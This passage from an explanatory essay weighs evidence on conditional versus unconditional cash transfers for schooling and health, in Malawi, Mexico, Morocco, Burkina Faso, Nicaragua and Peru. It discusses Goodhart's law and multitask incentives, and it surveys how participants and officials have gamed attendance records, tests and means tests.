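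The UCT girls also differed somewhat from the others at the start. They earned less money of their own and hoped for more schooling before marriage. With only 27 areas, random assignment can easily produce such gaps. Controlling for them barely changes the recipients' results. So the UCT almost certainly delayed marriage and pregnancy, but the extra income may have been only one of the reasons.

### Strict conditions and lax ones

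Malawi's CCT was unusually strict. *Conditional, unconditional and everything in between* (Baird, Ferreira and colleagues, 2014) pooled 35 studies from developing countries to see how much strictness matters elsewhere. Twenty-six concerned CCTs, five concerned UCTs and four compared the two directly. The same team had published the details in *Relative Effectiveness of Conditional and Unconditional Cash Transfers for Schooling Outcomes* (2013).

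In the review, conditional transfers raised the odds of enrolment by 41 per cent and unconditional transfers by 23 per cent. The odds are the number of children in school for each child who is not, so raising enrolment from 75 to 80 children in 100 moves the odds from 3 to 1 to 4 to 1, an increase of a third. If conditions made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large between the two kinds of transfer about 18 times in 100, so this comparison does not establish that conditions matter.

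It does, however, put very different programmes under the same name. A World Bank blog post by one of the reviewers explains how they then gave each programme a score from 0 to 6. An old-age pension with no connection to children scored 0. Ecuador's Bono de Desarrollo Humano, which had a schooling condition on paper but no checks, scored 3. Progresa and Bolsa Família scored 4, for imperfect monitoring and minimal enforcement, and the Malawian CCT scored 6. The effect on enrolment grew with the score:

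| Type of programme | Improvement in the odds of enrolment | If 75 children in 100 would attend anyway, the number who attend |
|---|---|---|
| No schooling condition | 18 per cent | 78 |
| A condition with little or no monitoring or enforcement | 25 per cent | 79 |
| A condition that officials monitor and enforce | 60 per cent | 83 |

The right-hand column applies the reviewers' odds to their example of 75 children in 100. Money with strict conditions raises the odds of being in school by 60 per cent, which in this example brings about five more children in 100 into school than money alone. A condition that officials rarely enforce brings in only one more. The two most famous CCT programmes are in the middle group, with rarely enforced conditions, though Bolsa Família's stricter years, from 2007, would probably deserve a higher score.

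The reviewers devised the scale after they had published their study plan and read the programme descriptions. Two of them scored every programme independently, then agreed on a final score. The link between strictness and enrolment remained when they checked other possible explanations, including the size of the payment, whether it went to the mother, and whether the programme was a small pilot or a national scheme. But this is a correlation between programmes in different countries, and governments able to monitor attendance every month may also run better schools.

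### Families who did not know about the condition

Because of administrative problems, some Mexican families received Progresa's money without having to meet the condition. Alan de Brauw and John Hoddinott compared them with other recipients, as summarised in *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?* (Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues, 2015). The condition made no difference to whether children went to primary school, but children who had to meet it were significantly more likely to move on to secondary school. This matches the pattern Schultz found for the programme as a whole. In Ecuador, Norbert Schady and Maria Caridad Araujo found lower enrolment among families who thought the money came without a condition, although the government was not enforcing one on anybody. These comparisons are weaker evidence than random assignment, because families who know the rules may also be closer to the school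 or care more about it.

Benhassine and colleagues ran a randomised test with Morocco's education ministry of a programme called Tayssir, in poor rural areas where about 40 per cent of pupils dropped out before finishing primary school. Of 320 school districts, 260 received payments and 60 did not. In about a third of the 260, the payment was a labelled cash transfer with no attendance rule. In the rest, a child who missed school more than four times in a month lost that month's money. The payments were small, at 8 to 13 dollars a month for each child, or about 5 per cent of the average household's spending.

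The money was clearly labelled as support for schooling. Parents had to sign up at the school with the headmaster, who in practice enrolled the child in a class at the same time. The flyers showed pupils at their desks and the words "So that your child's seat is not left empty".

Researchers visited the schools, usually without warning, to check attendance. Over two years the labelled transfer cut drop-out by 76 per cent among children who were enrolled at the start. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Conditional Cash Transfers for Education in Morocco* reports a fall of about 7 percentage points, which implies a decline from roughly 9 per cent to 2. Among children who had already left school, the number who returned rose by 82 per cent. Adding the attendance rule did not improve these results and, if anything, weakened them, particularly for children who had already dropped out.

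Benhassine and colleagues think parents took the programme as a signal that education mattered. By the end of the second year, parents in every paid group expected more from schooling and thought better of the local school, although the payments had changed neither the school nor the job market. Fewer of them reported that a child had left school because the child did not want to go.

Most parents in Morocco's conditional districts did not know that they faced a condition, so the experiment there does not show that conditions are useless. In the first year, about half the parents in both groups thought the money depended on attendance, as one would expect if they were guessing. By the second year, more than 80 per cent of parents receiving the labelled transfer knew that it did not. Most parents in the conditional districts believed the same about their own payments, since few children had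 missed enough school to lose any money. The share of parents who believed this differed by less than five percentage points between the two groups. The experiment therefore shows that a small payment with a clear purpose can have a large effect where parents are already inclined to send their children to school, but it is weak evidence of what a condition would have added if parents had known about it.

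Labelling a transfer is also much cheaper than enforcing a condition. In Progresa, selecting poor families and checking the conditions together made up 60 per cent of administrative costs, and Morocco's labelled transfer involved neither.

### Children whom parents would not have chosen to send

*Cash Transfers and Child Schooling* (Akresh, de Walque and Kazianga, 2013) reports a trial from about the same time in rural Burkina Faso, where far fewer children went to school. The trial randomly assigned 75 villages to conditional payments, unconditional payments or none. The payments were small, at about 18 dollars a year for a child aged 7 to 10 and 35 dollars for one aged 11 to 15. In the conditional villages, each child had to attend more than 90 per cent of school days in the quarter. A village committee handed out the money away from the school, so the unconditional payment was not labelled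 as money for schooling.

Parents reported that 66 per cent of their children were enrolled, but the school rolls showed 49 per cent, so Akresh and colleagues relied mainly on the rolls. Neither the conditional nor the unconditional payment had any effect in the first year, because the money arrived two months after school fees were due. In the second year both payments raised enrolment by about 22 per cent among boys and by nearly 30 per cent among children who had done well on a reasoning test, so the condition added nothing for these children.

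The condition mattered for children who were already less likely to be in school. Among girls, the conditional payment raised enrolment by 9.2 percentage points, while the unconditional one had no clear effect. Among children with low scores on the reasoning test, the conditional payment raised enrolment by 17.4 points and the unconditional one by 9.2. The gap was similar for seven- and eight-year-olds and for children who were not enrolled at the start.

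Akresh and colleagues explain this by the fact that many families in the region send only some of their children to school. A father who wants to educate his cleverest son but cannot afford the fees will enrol him whether or not the payment is conditional. If he would rather keep a daughter at home, he will send her only if the payment depends on her going to school.

In a companion paper, *Alternative Cash Transfer Delivery Mechanisms*, Akresh, de Walque and Kazianga report that conditional payments increased young children's preventive clinic visits, while unconditional payments did not.

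The condition also made the programme cheaper for each extra child it brought into school, at 89 dollars a year in payments compared with 194 without the condition. These figures leave out monitoring, which cost little because volunteers on village committees checked whether people followed the rules. A national programme might not find enough volunteers.

A condition can also help parents who want their child in school but cannot be sure that the child goes. A mother at work all day may not learn that her son has been skipping lessons, but when a payment stops, she learns that something is wrong. Leonardo Bursztyn and Lucas Coffman found that parents in Brazilian favelas preferred conditional payments because the conditions helped them monitor their children. Bolsa Família's penalty messages also alerted parents, though up to six months late.

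If this is the main problem, a text message from the school might work as well as a penalty. But the problem does not arise everywhere. In Malawi, Baird and colleagues found no conflict between girls and their parents over schooling, and paying more of the money directly to the girls did not improve attendance.

### What the condition costs those who fail it

Enforcing a condition takes money from people who don't meet it. Baird and colleagues estimate that about 61 in 100 of the Malawian schoolgirls they studied would be in school with either kind of payment, 8 would be there only if the payment depended on it, and 31 would leave in both cases. So for every girl the condition kept in school, nearly four others lost the money. These shares are approximate, since they come from enrolment in early 2010 and a girl could lose her payment one month and regain it the next. The payment records show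 a similar pattern, with girls in the conditional group collecting an average of 14.1 of 20 possible payments and girls in the unconditional group collecting 17.9.

The conditional programme therefore paid out 19 per cent less per girl. Baird and colleagues point out that this saving would more than cover the cost of checking attendance in most programmes. But it came largely from girls who had left school, who were at the greatest risk of early marriage.

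Other programmes leave out similar numbers of children. Among 15-year-olds who were in school when Progresa began, 31.3 per cent in the Progresa villages still dropped out, while the programme kept another 6.4 per cent in school. A Cambodian scholarship raised enrolment by about 25 points from a base of 44 per cent, one of the largest effects on record, but still left 31 children in 100 out of school. Some of the children who stayed because of these payments would probably have stayed for unconditional money too, so the condition itself changed the behaviour of even fewer. These counts also exclude families who met the condition but lost money through faulty records.

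Whether the condition is worth imposing depends on how much the extra schooling and the lost income matter. Let *c* be the share of people whose behaviour the condition changes and *n* the share who fail it. If the change is worth *S* to each person who makes it and the payment is worth *M* to each person who loses it, the condition does more good than harm when *cS* is greater than *nM*. With the Malawian shares, 8*S* must exceed 31*M*, so staying in school has to be worth almost four times as much to a girl as the money is to one who has left. The government can spend the withheld money on something else, which lowers the threshold somewhat.

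*M* varies widely from place to place. For a Malawian girl out of school, a few dollars a month may have made the difference between marrying at 17 and waiting. Baird and colleagues expect a different result in Bangladesh, where the bride's family pays a dowry. Unconditional money there might not delay a wedding, or might even bring it forward by helping the family pay for it, so girls would lose less under a condition. *M* also rises with the share of a family's income at stake. The Malawian payments came to about a tenth of household spending, and a family that lived mainly on such a payment would lose far more by failing the condition.

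## When the paid behaviour rises, does the goal behind it improve?

The Malawian calculation compares the value of extra schooling with the money that other girls lose, so a condition is worth imposing only if the extra schooling does some good. Attendance is only a proxy for learning and higher pay in adulthood, and it can rise without improving either, even when the registers are accurate.

### Why a paid proxy can drift away from its goal

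In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a reliable statistical pattern is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This is the original form of Goodhart's law. A more popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, according to the newsletter post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*. The post adds that Goodhart can hardly have opposed all targets, since he advised on the 1989 law that introduced inflation targeting in New Zealand.

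Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways this collapse happens. One is causal, where pushing up the proxy breaks its link to the goal. Children who attend more usually score higher in tests, partly because they learn from the lessons and partly because parents who insist on attendance also tend to check homework and read with their children. Paying for attendance adds lessons but doesn't make parents check more homework or read more with their children. So even if nobody cheats, scores will rise by less than we would expect from the earlier correlation.

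A payment can also do harm by drawing effort away from things nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) make this argument in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using the example of teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores. Suppose a teacher has 25 hours a week. Pupils gain 3√*a* points from *a* hours spent on basic skills, which a test covers, and 4√*b* points from *b* hours on writing and discussion, which it does not.

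| How the school pays | Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills | Tested gain | Untested gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 9 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Small bonus for test scores | 16 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Large bonus | 25 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Large bonus, and the teacher works 11 extra hours | 36 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The first row shows the best use of 25 hours. In the last row, the teacher works much harder and the tested gain doubles, but the pupils learn less in total, though a school that looked only at the test would count this as a success.

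In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main case, the teacher cares only how many hours she works, not what she does in them, so she spends each hour on whichever task pays most. She will do both tasks only if they pay the same at the margin. If the school cannot measure discussion, it cannot pay for it, and any bonus for test scores moves all her hours to the test. A teacher who cares about discussion for its own sake would give up only part of it, as in the second row. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when good measures of one task exist. The case for paying for an activity weakens as the activities competing for the same time become harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the unmeasurable ones to another.

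The argument depends on the paid behaviour taking time from something else. A child who goes to school gives up paid work or housework, which Progresa's designers were happy to see less of. Adults under the post-automation proposals would often give up something valuable. If a woman earns credits for attending a course on emotional intelligence but nothing for spending evenings with her father, she has a reason to see less of him.

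### Attendance and learning

The evidence on learning is limited and rather discouraging. The review by Baird and colleagues found clear gains in enrolment but concluded that the effect on test scores is "small at best". Few of the studies it covered measured learning. In Mexico, children from the villages that joined Progresa early were still ahead in years of schooling six years after the programme began, but not in what they had learned, according to earlier evaluations summarised by Araujo and Macours (2021), in *Education, Income and Mobility*.

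Average learning gains are disappointing partly because most children offered a grant would have made the same enrolment choice without it. Suppose a grant raises enrolment by 8.7 percentage points, as Schultz estimated for Mexican children who had finished primary school, and the extra schooling raises those children's scores by half a standard deviation, which would be a very large effect. The average gain among everyone offered the grant is then 0.087 × 0.5, or about 0.04 of a standard deviation, which most experiments are far too small to detect. A near-zero average therefore can't show whether schools taught the extra pupils well or taught them nothing.

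Tests taken in class can understate a grant's effect on learning, because keeping weaker pupils in school brings down the average score. The small gain in English among the Malawian girls is less open to this bias because they took the test at home, whether or not they were still enrolled.

### Clinic visits and health

Payments raise the use of health services fairly reliably. *Financing for equity for women's, children's and adolescents' health*, a 2024 review, found 48 studies of conditional cash transfers and health-care use, and 40 of them reported that the transfers can increase use. Health itself improves less consistently. *Conditional cash transfers and the creation of equal opportunities of health* (2017) reviewed 17 studies of children and found mostly good results for vaccination and illness, but mixed results for deaths and physical measurements such as height.

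Some of the better results come from Progresa, one of the best-known programmes. In its first years, young children in the early villages grew taller and fewer of them had anaemia. But such programmes give families money as well as a reason to visit the clinic, and the money buys food. *Unjust Conditions* (Cookson, 2018), a study of Peru's CCT programme, attributes better growth in children to what is probably a combination of the clinic and the extra spending. The gains in height therefore do not show that the paid visits made children healthier.

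Childbirth is a cleaner test, since the payment is for a single event. In 2005 India launched Janani Suraksha Yojana (JSY), which pays women to give birth in a health facility. At the time India had about a fifth of the world's maternal deaths, and three-quarters of those occurred in nine states. Randive, Diwan and De Costa (2013) explain in *India's Conditional Cash Transfer Programme (the JSY) to Promote Institutional Birth* that the government expected the cash to bring more women into facilities and the facilities to save more lives. Ng, Misra and colleagues (2014) report in *An assessment of the impact of the JSY cash transfer program* that after seven years and 54 million recipients, several studies had shown that JSY increased facility births, but few had examined deaths. Facility births are easy to count, but maternal deaths are so rare that a study needs an enormous number of births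 to detect a change.

Where women give birth also matters. *The effects of cash transfers and vouchers on the use and quality of maternity care services*, a 2017 review, describes a Guatemalan programme that seems to have raised births in small public facilities by 3 percentage points and lowered births in public hospitals by 5 points, at least in the areas that joined first. If small facilities are worse at handling a haemorrhage or an obstructed labour, some mothers may have been less safe, even though they gave birth in a health facility.

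### The children as adults

The long-run evidence is more favourable to the programmes, particularly in Mexico. Parker and Vogl (2023), in *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Improve Economic Outcomes in the Next Generation?*, used census records to compare people who were of primary-school age when Progresa began with people a few years older, whom the grants had reached too late to keep in school. They then checked whether the younger group's advantage was larger in municipalities where the government enrolled many families before 2000 than in those where it enrolled them later.

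In municipalities that the programme fully covered from the start, women completed 1 to 1.6 more grades, well above the two-thirds of a year that Schultz had forecast for boys and girls together. They were 6 to 8 percentage points more likely to work for pay, and their average earnings rose by about 40 per cent. The share in paid work rose by a similar proportion, so most of the extra earnings probably came from more women having jobs rather than from higher pay in each job. Parker and Vogl estimate that Progresa accounts for between a third and a half of the narrowing of the gender gap in secondary schooling in Mexico's poorest states.

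The results for men are weaker. They gained a little schooling, moved away more often and lived in somewhat better houses, but Parker and Vogl could not separate most of these changes from poor areas catching up in general. The sample contains 16 per cent fewer men than women, because more young men emigrate or die by violence, and the missing men may be the ones who gained most. Some of the benefit may come later, if Marquez-Padilla and colleagues are right that Mexican men who finish high school benefit from it only in their early forties.

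Araujo and Macours used the original village experiment instead. In 2017 they traced 93 per cent of nearly 7,000 people from the 506 villages, including many who had gone to the United States. They report that the control villages joined the programme at the end of 1999, so the study compares children whose villages joined a year and a half apart. It measures the effect of joining earlier and leaves out any gains that both groups made.

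For children finishing primary school in 1998, the early start added 0.3 to 0.4 years of schooling. In their early thirties they earned 16 per cent more from work, were more likely to have moved to the United States and had become parents about half a year later. Economists often put the return to a year of schooling at around 10 per cent, so 0.4 of a year would add about 4 per cent. If the 16 per cent is accurate, something besides time in class must have contributed. Araujo and Macours suggest migration. Children from small villages often had to go elsewhere for secondary school, where they met people who could later help them find work in other places.

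Attendance seems to have raised incomes in Mexico even though children showed no extra knowledge on tests a few years into the programme. Test scores are themselves a proxy, and they may miss some of what these children gained from school, such as a certificate or contacts outside the village.

The most detailed account of how the effects came about comes from Nicaragua. For three years, its Red de Protección Social paid families an average of 18 per cent of their previous spending. Mothers had to attend health workshops and take young children to the clinic, and children aged 7 to 13 who had not finished fourth grade had to go to school. The government randomly chose 21 localities to begin in 2000, and another 21 joined in 2003, just before the first group's payments stopped. Barham, Macours and Maluccio interviewed the children ten years after the programme began, when they were young adults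 (*Experimental Evidence from a Conditional Cash Transfer Program*, 2023).

They focused on those who had been 9 to 12 years old in 2000, the ages when rural children tended to leave school. Young men from the early localities had more schooling and scored nearly 0.2 standard deviations higher on tests of learning. They also earned about 15 per cent more for each month they worked, partly because they travelled for better-paid temporary jobs. The designers of CCTs had intended this sequence, from attendance to learning to income.

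Among the young women, those from the early localities had more schooling and were more likely to work, but they had learned no more than those from the late localities. Girls in rural Nicaragua usually stay in school longer than boys, so the late group may have had time to catch up. The early group had also reached puberty later, started having children later and weighed less for their height. Barham and colleagues link these differences to the ages at which the girls' families had extra money for food. The programme may therefore have affected women's work as much through nutrition and the timing of births as through schooling.

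Results elsewhere are less impressive. Parker and Vogl summarise follow-ups in several countries:

- In Honduras, a pilot programme increased schooling and men's migration abroad but had little clear effect on work.
- In Malawi, the conditional payments raised schooling for some of the girls, but their work prospects were no better two to four years after the money stopped.
- Malawi's unconditional payments had delayed marriage, but that effect disappeared within two years.
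- In Ecuador, where the government did not enforce any condition, a ten-year follow-up found mixed results for education and none for work.

Unlike the pilots in Honduras and Malawi, Progresa lasted for more than twenty years, so a child could receive support all the way through school. But none of the Mexican or Nicaraguan estimates separates the effect of the condition from that of the money. Mexican families who joined early had extra income for longer as well as a reason to send their children to school, and Parker and Vogl acknowledge that the children's better housing in adulthood may simply reflect having richer parents. In Nicaragua both groups could receive payments for three years, but the early group had both the money and the condition when its children were at the age when pupils tend to drop out.

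### Paying for effort or for results

If a proxy is only loosely tied to its goal, a government might try paying for the goal directly. Roland Fryer, an economist at Harvard, tested both approaches in randomised trials in American city schools. Some trials paid pupils for results, meaning test scores or grades, and others paid for inputs, the things a pupil does to learn. *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) covers Dallas, New York and Chicago. *The Power and Pitfalls of Education Incentives* (Allan and Fryer, 2011) adds Washington and Houston, and *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education* (Fryer, Devi and Holden, 2016) gives fuller results for those two cities.

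The table converts the effects into months of schooling, using Allan and Fryer's rule that 0.08 of a standard deviation is worth one month.

| City | What earned money | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Scores in ten tests, up to $25 or $50 each | Between −0.4 and +0.8 months; could all be chance |
| Chicago | Grades in five subjects, up to $250 per report card | −0.1 months in reading and maths; could be chance |
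| Dallas | $2 for each book read, checked by a quiz | +2.3 months in reading for pupils tested in English; −2.1 for those tested in Spanish |
| Washington | Attendance, behaviour and three other measures, up to $100 a fortnight | +1.9 months in reading and +1.8 in maths for each year of payment |
| Houston | $2 for each maths skill mastered | +1 month in maths; lower scores in science and social studies |

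Allan and Fryer conclude that schools should pay for inputs. Pupils can decide to read a book or come to class, but they may not know how to raise their scores. The weaker ninth-graders in Family Rewards seem to have had the same difficulty. In New York, 90 per cent of the pupils understood how the scheme worked, so confusion about the rules was not the problem.

The New York result is solid, because the trial covered 121 schools and nearly 16,000 pupils and the estimates are close to zero. The evidence that paying for inputs works is weaker. In Dallas the average effect across all pupils was also about zero, because losses among pupils tested in Spanish cancelled out the gains. In Washington only 17 schools received the payments, and the pooled estimates fall just short of statistical significance once the analysis accounts for similar results among pupils in the same school. Paying for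 results has also succeeded in some cases. Fryer notes that a scholarship for the top-scoring girls in two Kenyan districts raised girls' scores by 0.19 standard deviations and boys' by 0.08, although boys could not win it.

A trial in Houston comes closest to a real-life version of the teacher with 25 hours. It paid fifth-graders, their parents and their teachers, almost entirely for progress in maths. The children mastered more than twice as many maths skills as those in the comparison schools. Their maths scores on the state test rose only slightly, partly because the paid exercises did not match the test closely, and they did worse in the subjects that earned nothing. The fall in reading, about half a month, could be due to chance, but the falls in science and social studies were too large for that.

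The loss was among the weaker pupils. Children who started with high maths scores improved in maths and kept up in reading. Those who started with low scores also did more of the paid exercises, but their maths scores did not improve and their other subjects suffered. Two years after the payments ended, they were still about a month and a half behind in reading. *Multitasking, Dynamic Complementarities, and Incentives* (Fryer and Holden, 2013), an earlier paper on the same trial, explains how a temporary payment could do lasting damage. Learning builds on itself, so a child who reads less in one year finds the next year's reading harder.

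Washington's scheme avoided this. It rewarded several kinds of behaviour that help in every subject, and scores rose in both reading and maths. Fryer and colleagues conclude that paying one group for many inputs works better than paying many people for a single input. They acknowledge that some of the difference may come from the schools, because the two schemes ran in different cities.

### When a proxy works

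Paying for a behaviour advances the goal when the behaviour produces the intended result in the people the payment persuades. Vaccination meets this test better than the other behaviours that programmes usually pay for. A vaccine protects a child whose mother came for the money just as well as one whose mother would have come anyway, which may be why the reviews are most positive about vaccination. The benefit of attending school depends on the lessons, and the benefit of giving birth in a clinic depends on what the staff can do in an emergency.

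The activities proposed for a world after automation vary just as much. The paid behaviour in Lee's stipend for care work is close to the goal, because an old man who has company already has most of the benefit. The danger, as in the teacher example, is that hours are easier to count than kindness. A course meant to make people less prone to anger depends on a much longer chain of causes. Someone may attend every session and be no calmer a year later, and nobody has long-term records comparable to the twenty years of Mexican income records to check whether such courses help.

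The other requirement is a decent service for people to use. The Nicaraguan government expanded health services alongside its payments. The Honduran pilot tested cash with and without extra funding for services. One later study found gains in schooling only where the government provided both, while another, using individual records, found gains from cash alone.

Peru's CCT, Juntos, shows how a programme can completely overlook the services it pays people to use. It pays poor mothers every two months if their children use clinics and schools. Jim Kim, then president of the World Bank, praised it in 2017, and child stunting in Peru did fall from 30 per cent in 2007 to 17.5 per cent in 2013, although other things changed too. Cookson spent time with recipients in the Andes, where some women walked for three hours to reach a clinic. One of them, whom she calls Yesenia, had trained as a community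 health worker and ran the village day-care programme without pay. When doctors diagnosed her with breast cancer, the nearest treatment was ten hours away by bus. The Juntos payment would not cover her living costs there, and she had nobody to look after her two children.

Juntos never promised to treat cancer, so it did not fail its stated aims in her case, but the case does show how little health care was available to families who met its conditions. Officials in Lima judged the programme by a handful of numbers. A clinic visit was counted whether or not the clinic had the medicine the child needed, and Cookson argues in *Setting the Conditions*, a chapter of the same book, that the numbers hid the poor quality of the clinics and schools.

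## How do people game the conditions?

The clinic visits that Peru's officials counted did take place, but in other programmes schools have recorded absent children as present, and families have claimed to be poorer than they were. False reports like these widen the gap between what a programme measures and what it is meant to achieve, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes. Researchers usually detect them by comparing a programme's records with something participants could not easily alter, such as a headcount on an unannounced visit.

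### Teachers' registers

A scheme in Mumbai gave pupils grain for each month in which they attended more than 80 per cent of the time. Teachers kept the registers, so in practice they decided who got the grain. Linden and Shastry (2012), in *Grain inflation*, found that teachers exaggerated attendance more for girls, better students and children from lower castes, and less for Muslim children. The teachers seem to have acted partly from kindness and partly from prejudice. Their exaggeration also weakened the incentive, because a pupil whose teacher will mark her present anyway has less reason to come.

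In the Indian state of Bihar, pupils have had to attend at least 75 per cent of the time between April and September to receive money for uniforms and scholarships. The rule dates from the 2012/13 school year. Verma, Kumar and Gahlaut (2014), in *Attendance for Entitlement?*, sent surveyors to 120 schools in four districts without warning. Nearly all the schools (96 per cent) had taken the register that day, and the surveyors compared it with the number of children in the classrooms. The table gives both as a percentage of enrolled pupils, with the widest gap first:

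| Schools | Headcount | Register | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purnia, primary | 40 | 59 | 19 |
| Bhojpur, upper primary | 39 | 55 | 16 |
| Bhojpur, primary | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| Banka, primary | 54 | 64 | 10 |
| West Champaran, primary | 64 | 74 | 10 |
| Purnia, upper primary | 41 | 50 | 9 |
| West Champaran, upper primary | 57 | 66 | 9 |
| Banka, upper primary | 42 | 47 | 5 |

Attendance was higher in the register than in the headcount in all eight comparisons, by 11 percentage points on average. Not all of the gap comes from false records. The visits took place during the rice harvest, and some children may have come in the morning and left to help in the fields. Others may have gone home after the free school lunch.

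The attendance rule is also unlikely to explain the gap. The survey took place in November, when attendance no longer counted towards the 75 per cent, so a false mark could not have helped a child qualify. Verma and colleagues conjecture that schools wanted more money for lunches. The rule did put pressure on schools at other times. About 30 per cent of headmasters said that parents or villagers had tried to make them alter attendance records.

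Some pupils met the condition but were not paid in full. Among pupils whose caste made them eligible for a scholarship, 17 per cent had received the uniform money but no scholarship, although both depended on the same attendance record. Seventh-graders reported receiving an average of 1,150 rupees from a scholarship the government had set at 1,800. Verma and colleagues suggest that schools kept some of the money, since families did not always know how much they were due. Fewer than 5 per cent of pupils said they had paid a bribe.

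### Copying in a Mexican maths trial

A trial in Mexican high schools shows how much cheating a payment can add, because researchers randomly chose which schools would get the money. The programme, Aligning Learning Incentives, ran for three school years from 2008 in 88 schools with over 40,000 students. *Aligning Learning Incentives of Students and Teachers* (Behrman, Parker and colleagues, 2012) describes four groups of schools. In the first, students earned money for their own results in a maths test at the end of each year. In the second, only their maths teachers earned money. In the third, students, teachers and administrators all did, and in the fourth, nobody did. A student who rose from the lowest of four levels to the highest within a year could earn 15,000 pesos, or about 1,360 dollars.

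The organisers expected some cheating. Education ministry officials, not school staff, brought the tests, watched every classroom and took all the papers away. Afterwards the statistician George Wesolowsky compared the answer sheets of every pair of students in the same grade. Two students who know the material will give the same right answers, but they are unlikely to share a long run of identical wrong ones unless one has copied. He set a low threshold for suspicion, so Behrman and colleagues treat his results as upper limits on the amount of copying.

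In schools without payments, between 2 and 6 per cent of students were suspected of copying, depending on the grade and year. The share was similar where only teachers could earn money. It was much higher where students could earn money, and among eleventh graders in the third year it reached 19.8 per cent where only students could earn and 23.8 per cent where everyone could.

Behrman and colleagues then replaced each suspected copier's score with the score predicted from that student's earlier results. Students who had started high school in 2008 still finished 0.23 standard deviations ahead of the unpaid group when only students earned money, and 0.57 ahead when teachers and administrators did too. Copying therefore exaggerated a real gain, and differences in effort may have exaggerated it further, because students in the unpaid schools had little reason to try hard on this test. In the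 third year, twelfth-graders in the student-only group scored 0.19 standard deviations below the unpaid group on Mexico's national maths test, which carried no payment.

César Martinelli, Susan Parker and two co-authors analysed the same trial with a different method. They compared matching answers among students in the same classroom with matching answers among students in different rooms, who could hardly have copied from each other. The American Economic Association's *Learning to cheat* (2018) reports that 5 to 7.5 per cent of students cheated when they were not offered money. Among students who could earn money, the share was 11 per cent in the first year, about 27 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third. One explanation is that students did not believe they would be paid until they saw the money arrive, much as Brazilian families did not take penalties seriously until they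 saw them.

Cheating also varied widely between classrooms and schools. In one school, nobody in one classroom cheated, while more than 75 per cent of the students in another classroom did. Behrman and colleagues found that in one grade and year, three schools in the student-only group had 22 per cent of the group's students but 73 per cent of its copiers. All of these students faced the same payments, so local habits must have made much of the difference.

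Test results can be even more misleading when teachers supervise the tests. Singh (2020) audited the test records of Madhya Pradesh, an Indian state that tests about 7 million pupils a year, and found that cheating had severely inflated the scores, particularly those of the weakest pupils. In a later experiment in more than 2,400 schools in Andhra Pradesh, scores on teacher-supervised paper tests also greatly overstated what children knew.

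### Records that held up

Some checks have found little cheating. The roll calls in Malawi matched nearly every register. Teachers in Mexico had a reason to cheat but apparently did not. If they had seen the tests in advance, their students should have done especially well on the 30 per cent of questions that came up every year, but the students did no better on those than on the rest.

*Pay for Locally Monitored Performance?* (Cilliers, Kasirye and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a bonus would lead head teachers in Uganda to lie for their staff. Heads of 45 rural primary schools reported by mobile phone which teachers had come to work. In 25 schools chosen at random, teachers earned a bonus of about 23 dollars, or 30 per cent of a monthly salary, if the head reported them present every week for a month. In the other 20, the reports carried no bonus. The researchers also made spot visits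 and compared what they saw with the head's report on the same teacher for the same day.

Head teachers in both groups sometimes reported absent teachers as present, but they did so no more often when the bonus was at stake. Teachers in the bonus schools were 9 percentage points more likely to be at work, while the share whom heads reported as present rose by 15 points, from 46 to 61 per cent. Since false reports had not become more common, the other six points presumably came from heads starting to report teachers who had already been coming to work.

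Cilliers and colleagues explain this as a bargain between head and teacher. A head who cares at all about lessons can tell a teacher that the bonus depends on turning up. Signing a false report would give away the bonus, which is all the head has to offer, without getting the teacher to come in. If coming to work is very hard for the teacher, the two may still agree to lie, so the bonus can produce both more honest reports and more false ones. Which effect is larger depends on the place. In an earlier Kenyan scheme, which Cilliers and colleagues also discuss, heads who could reward teachers for attendance systematically overstated it, and teaching did not improve.

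Equipment can make lying harder. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, describes a scheme in which teachers proved their attendance with sealed cameras and faced a fine for breaking the seal. Nobody broke a seal, and attendance was 79 per cent among these teachers, compared with 58 per cent in the control group.

The Malawian and Ugandan checks may make the method look better than it is, because researchers were visiting the schools and participants had good reason to expect the visits. A national programme could not check attendance so often.

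### Hidden cars and altered poverty scores

Families can start gaming a programme when they apply, before it has paid for any behaviour. People who misstate their income or possessions are gaming the eligibility rules rather than the conditions on behaviour, so a family that hides its car may still send its children to school every day.

Applicants to Progresa filled in a form about their homes and belongings, and an official then visited to check. Martinelli and Parker (2009), in *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program*, compared the form with what the visitor found. According to figures that the economist Chris Blattman reproduced on his blog, 83 per cent of applicants with a car left it off the form, and 73 per cent of those with a phone left off the phone. A summary by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, gives about 80 per cent for vehicles in general.

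Some applicants claimed to have things they lacked. Nearly four in ten of those without a toilet said they had one, and a quarter of those without a concrete floor said they had one. These lies could only harm the applicants, because they made their households look less poor. Martinelli and Parker attribute them to embarrassment. Larger benefits led applicants to hide more of what they had and exaggerate less, as one would expect if people weigh embarrassment against money.

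In Colombia, officials seem to have altered households' poverty scores. The government introduced a census of the poor in the early 1990s and used it to give each household a score, which decided who could join a range of social programmes. Hamilton College's *Conover publishes paper* summarises Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover's 2011 findings on these scores. At first, some local politicians timed the household interviews to suit elections. Later, when local officials received the formula for the score, a sharp break appeared in the number of households exactly at the eligibility cut-off. Real poverty does not change abruptly at a number that an office has chosen, so somebody must have been moving households across the line.

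A government could make a means test harder to game by keeping the formula secret, but it cannot keep a condition secret, because people have to know which behaviour earns the payment. Atkinson's participation income would have no means test, so people would have no reason to hide assets such as a car, but they would have a reason to overstate how much caring, studying or volunteering they do.

### Marrying at eighteen

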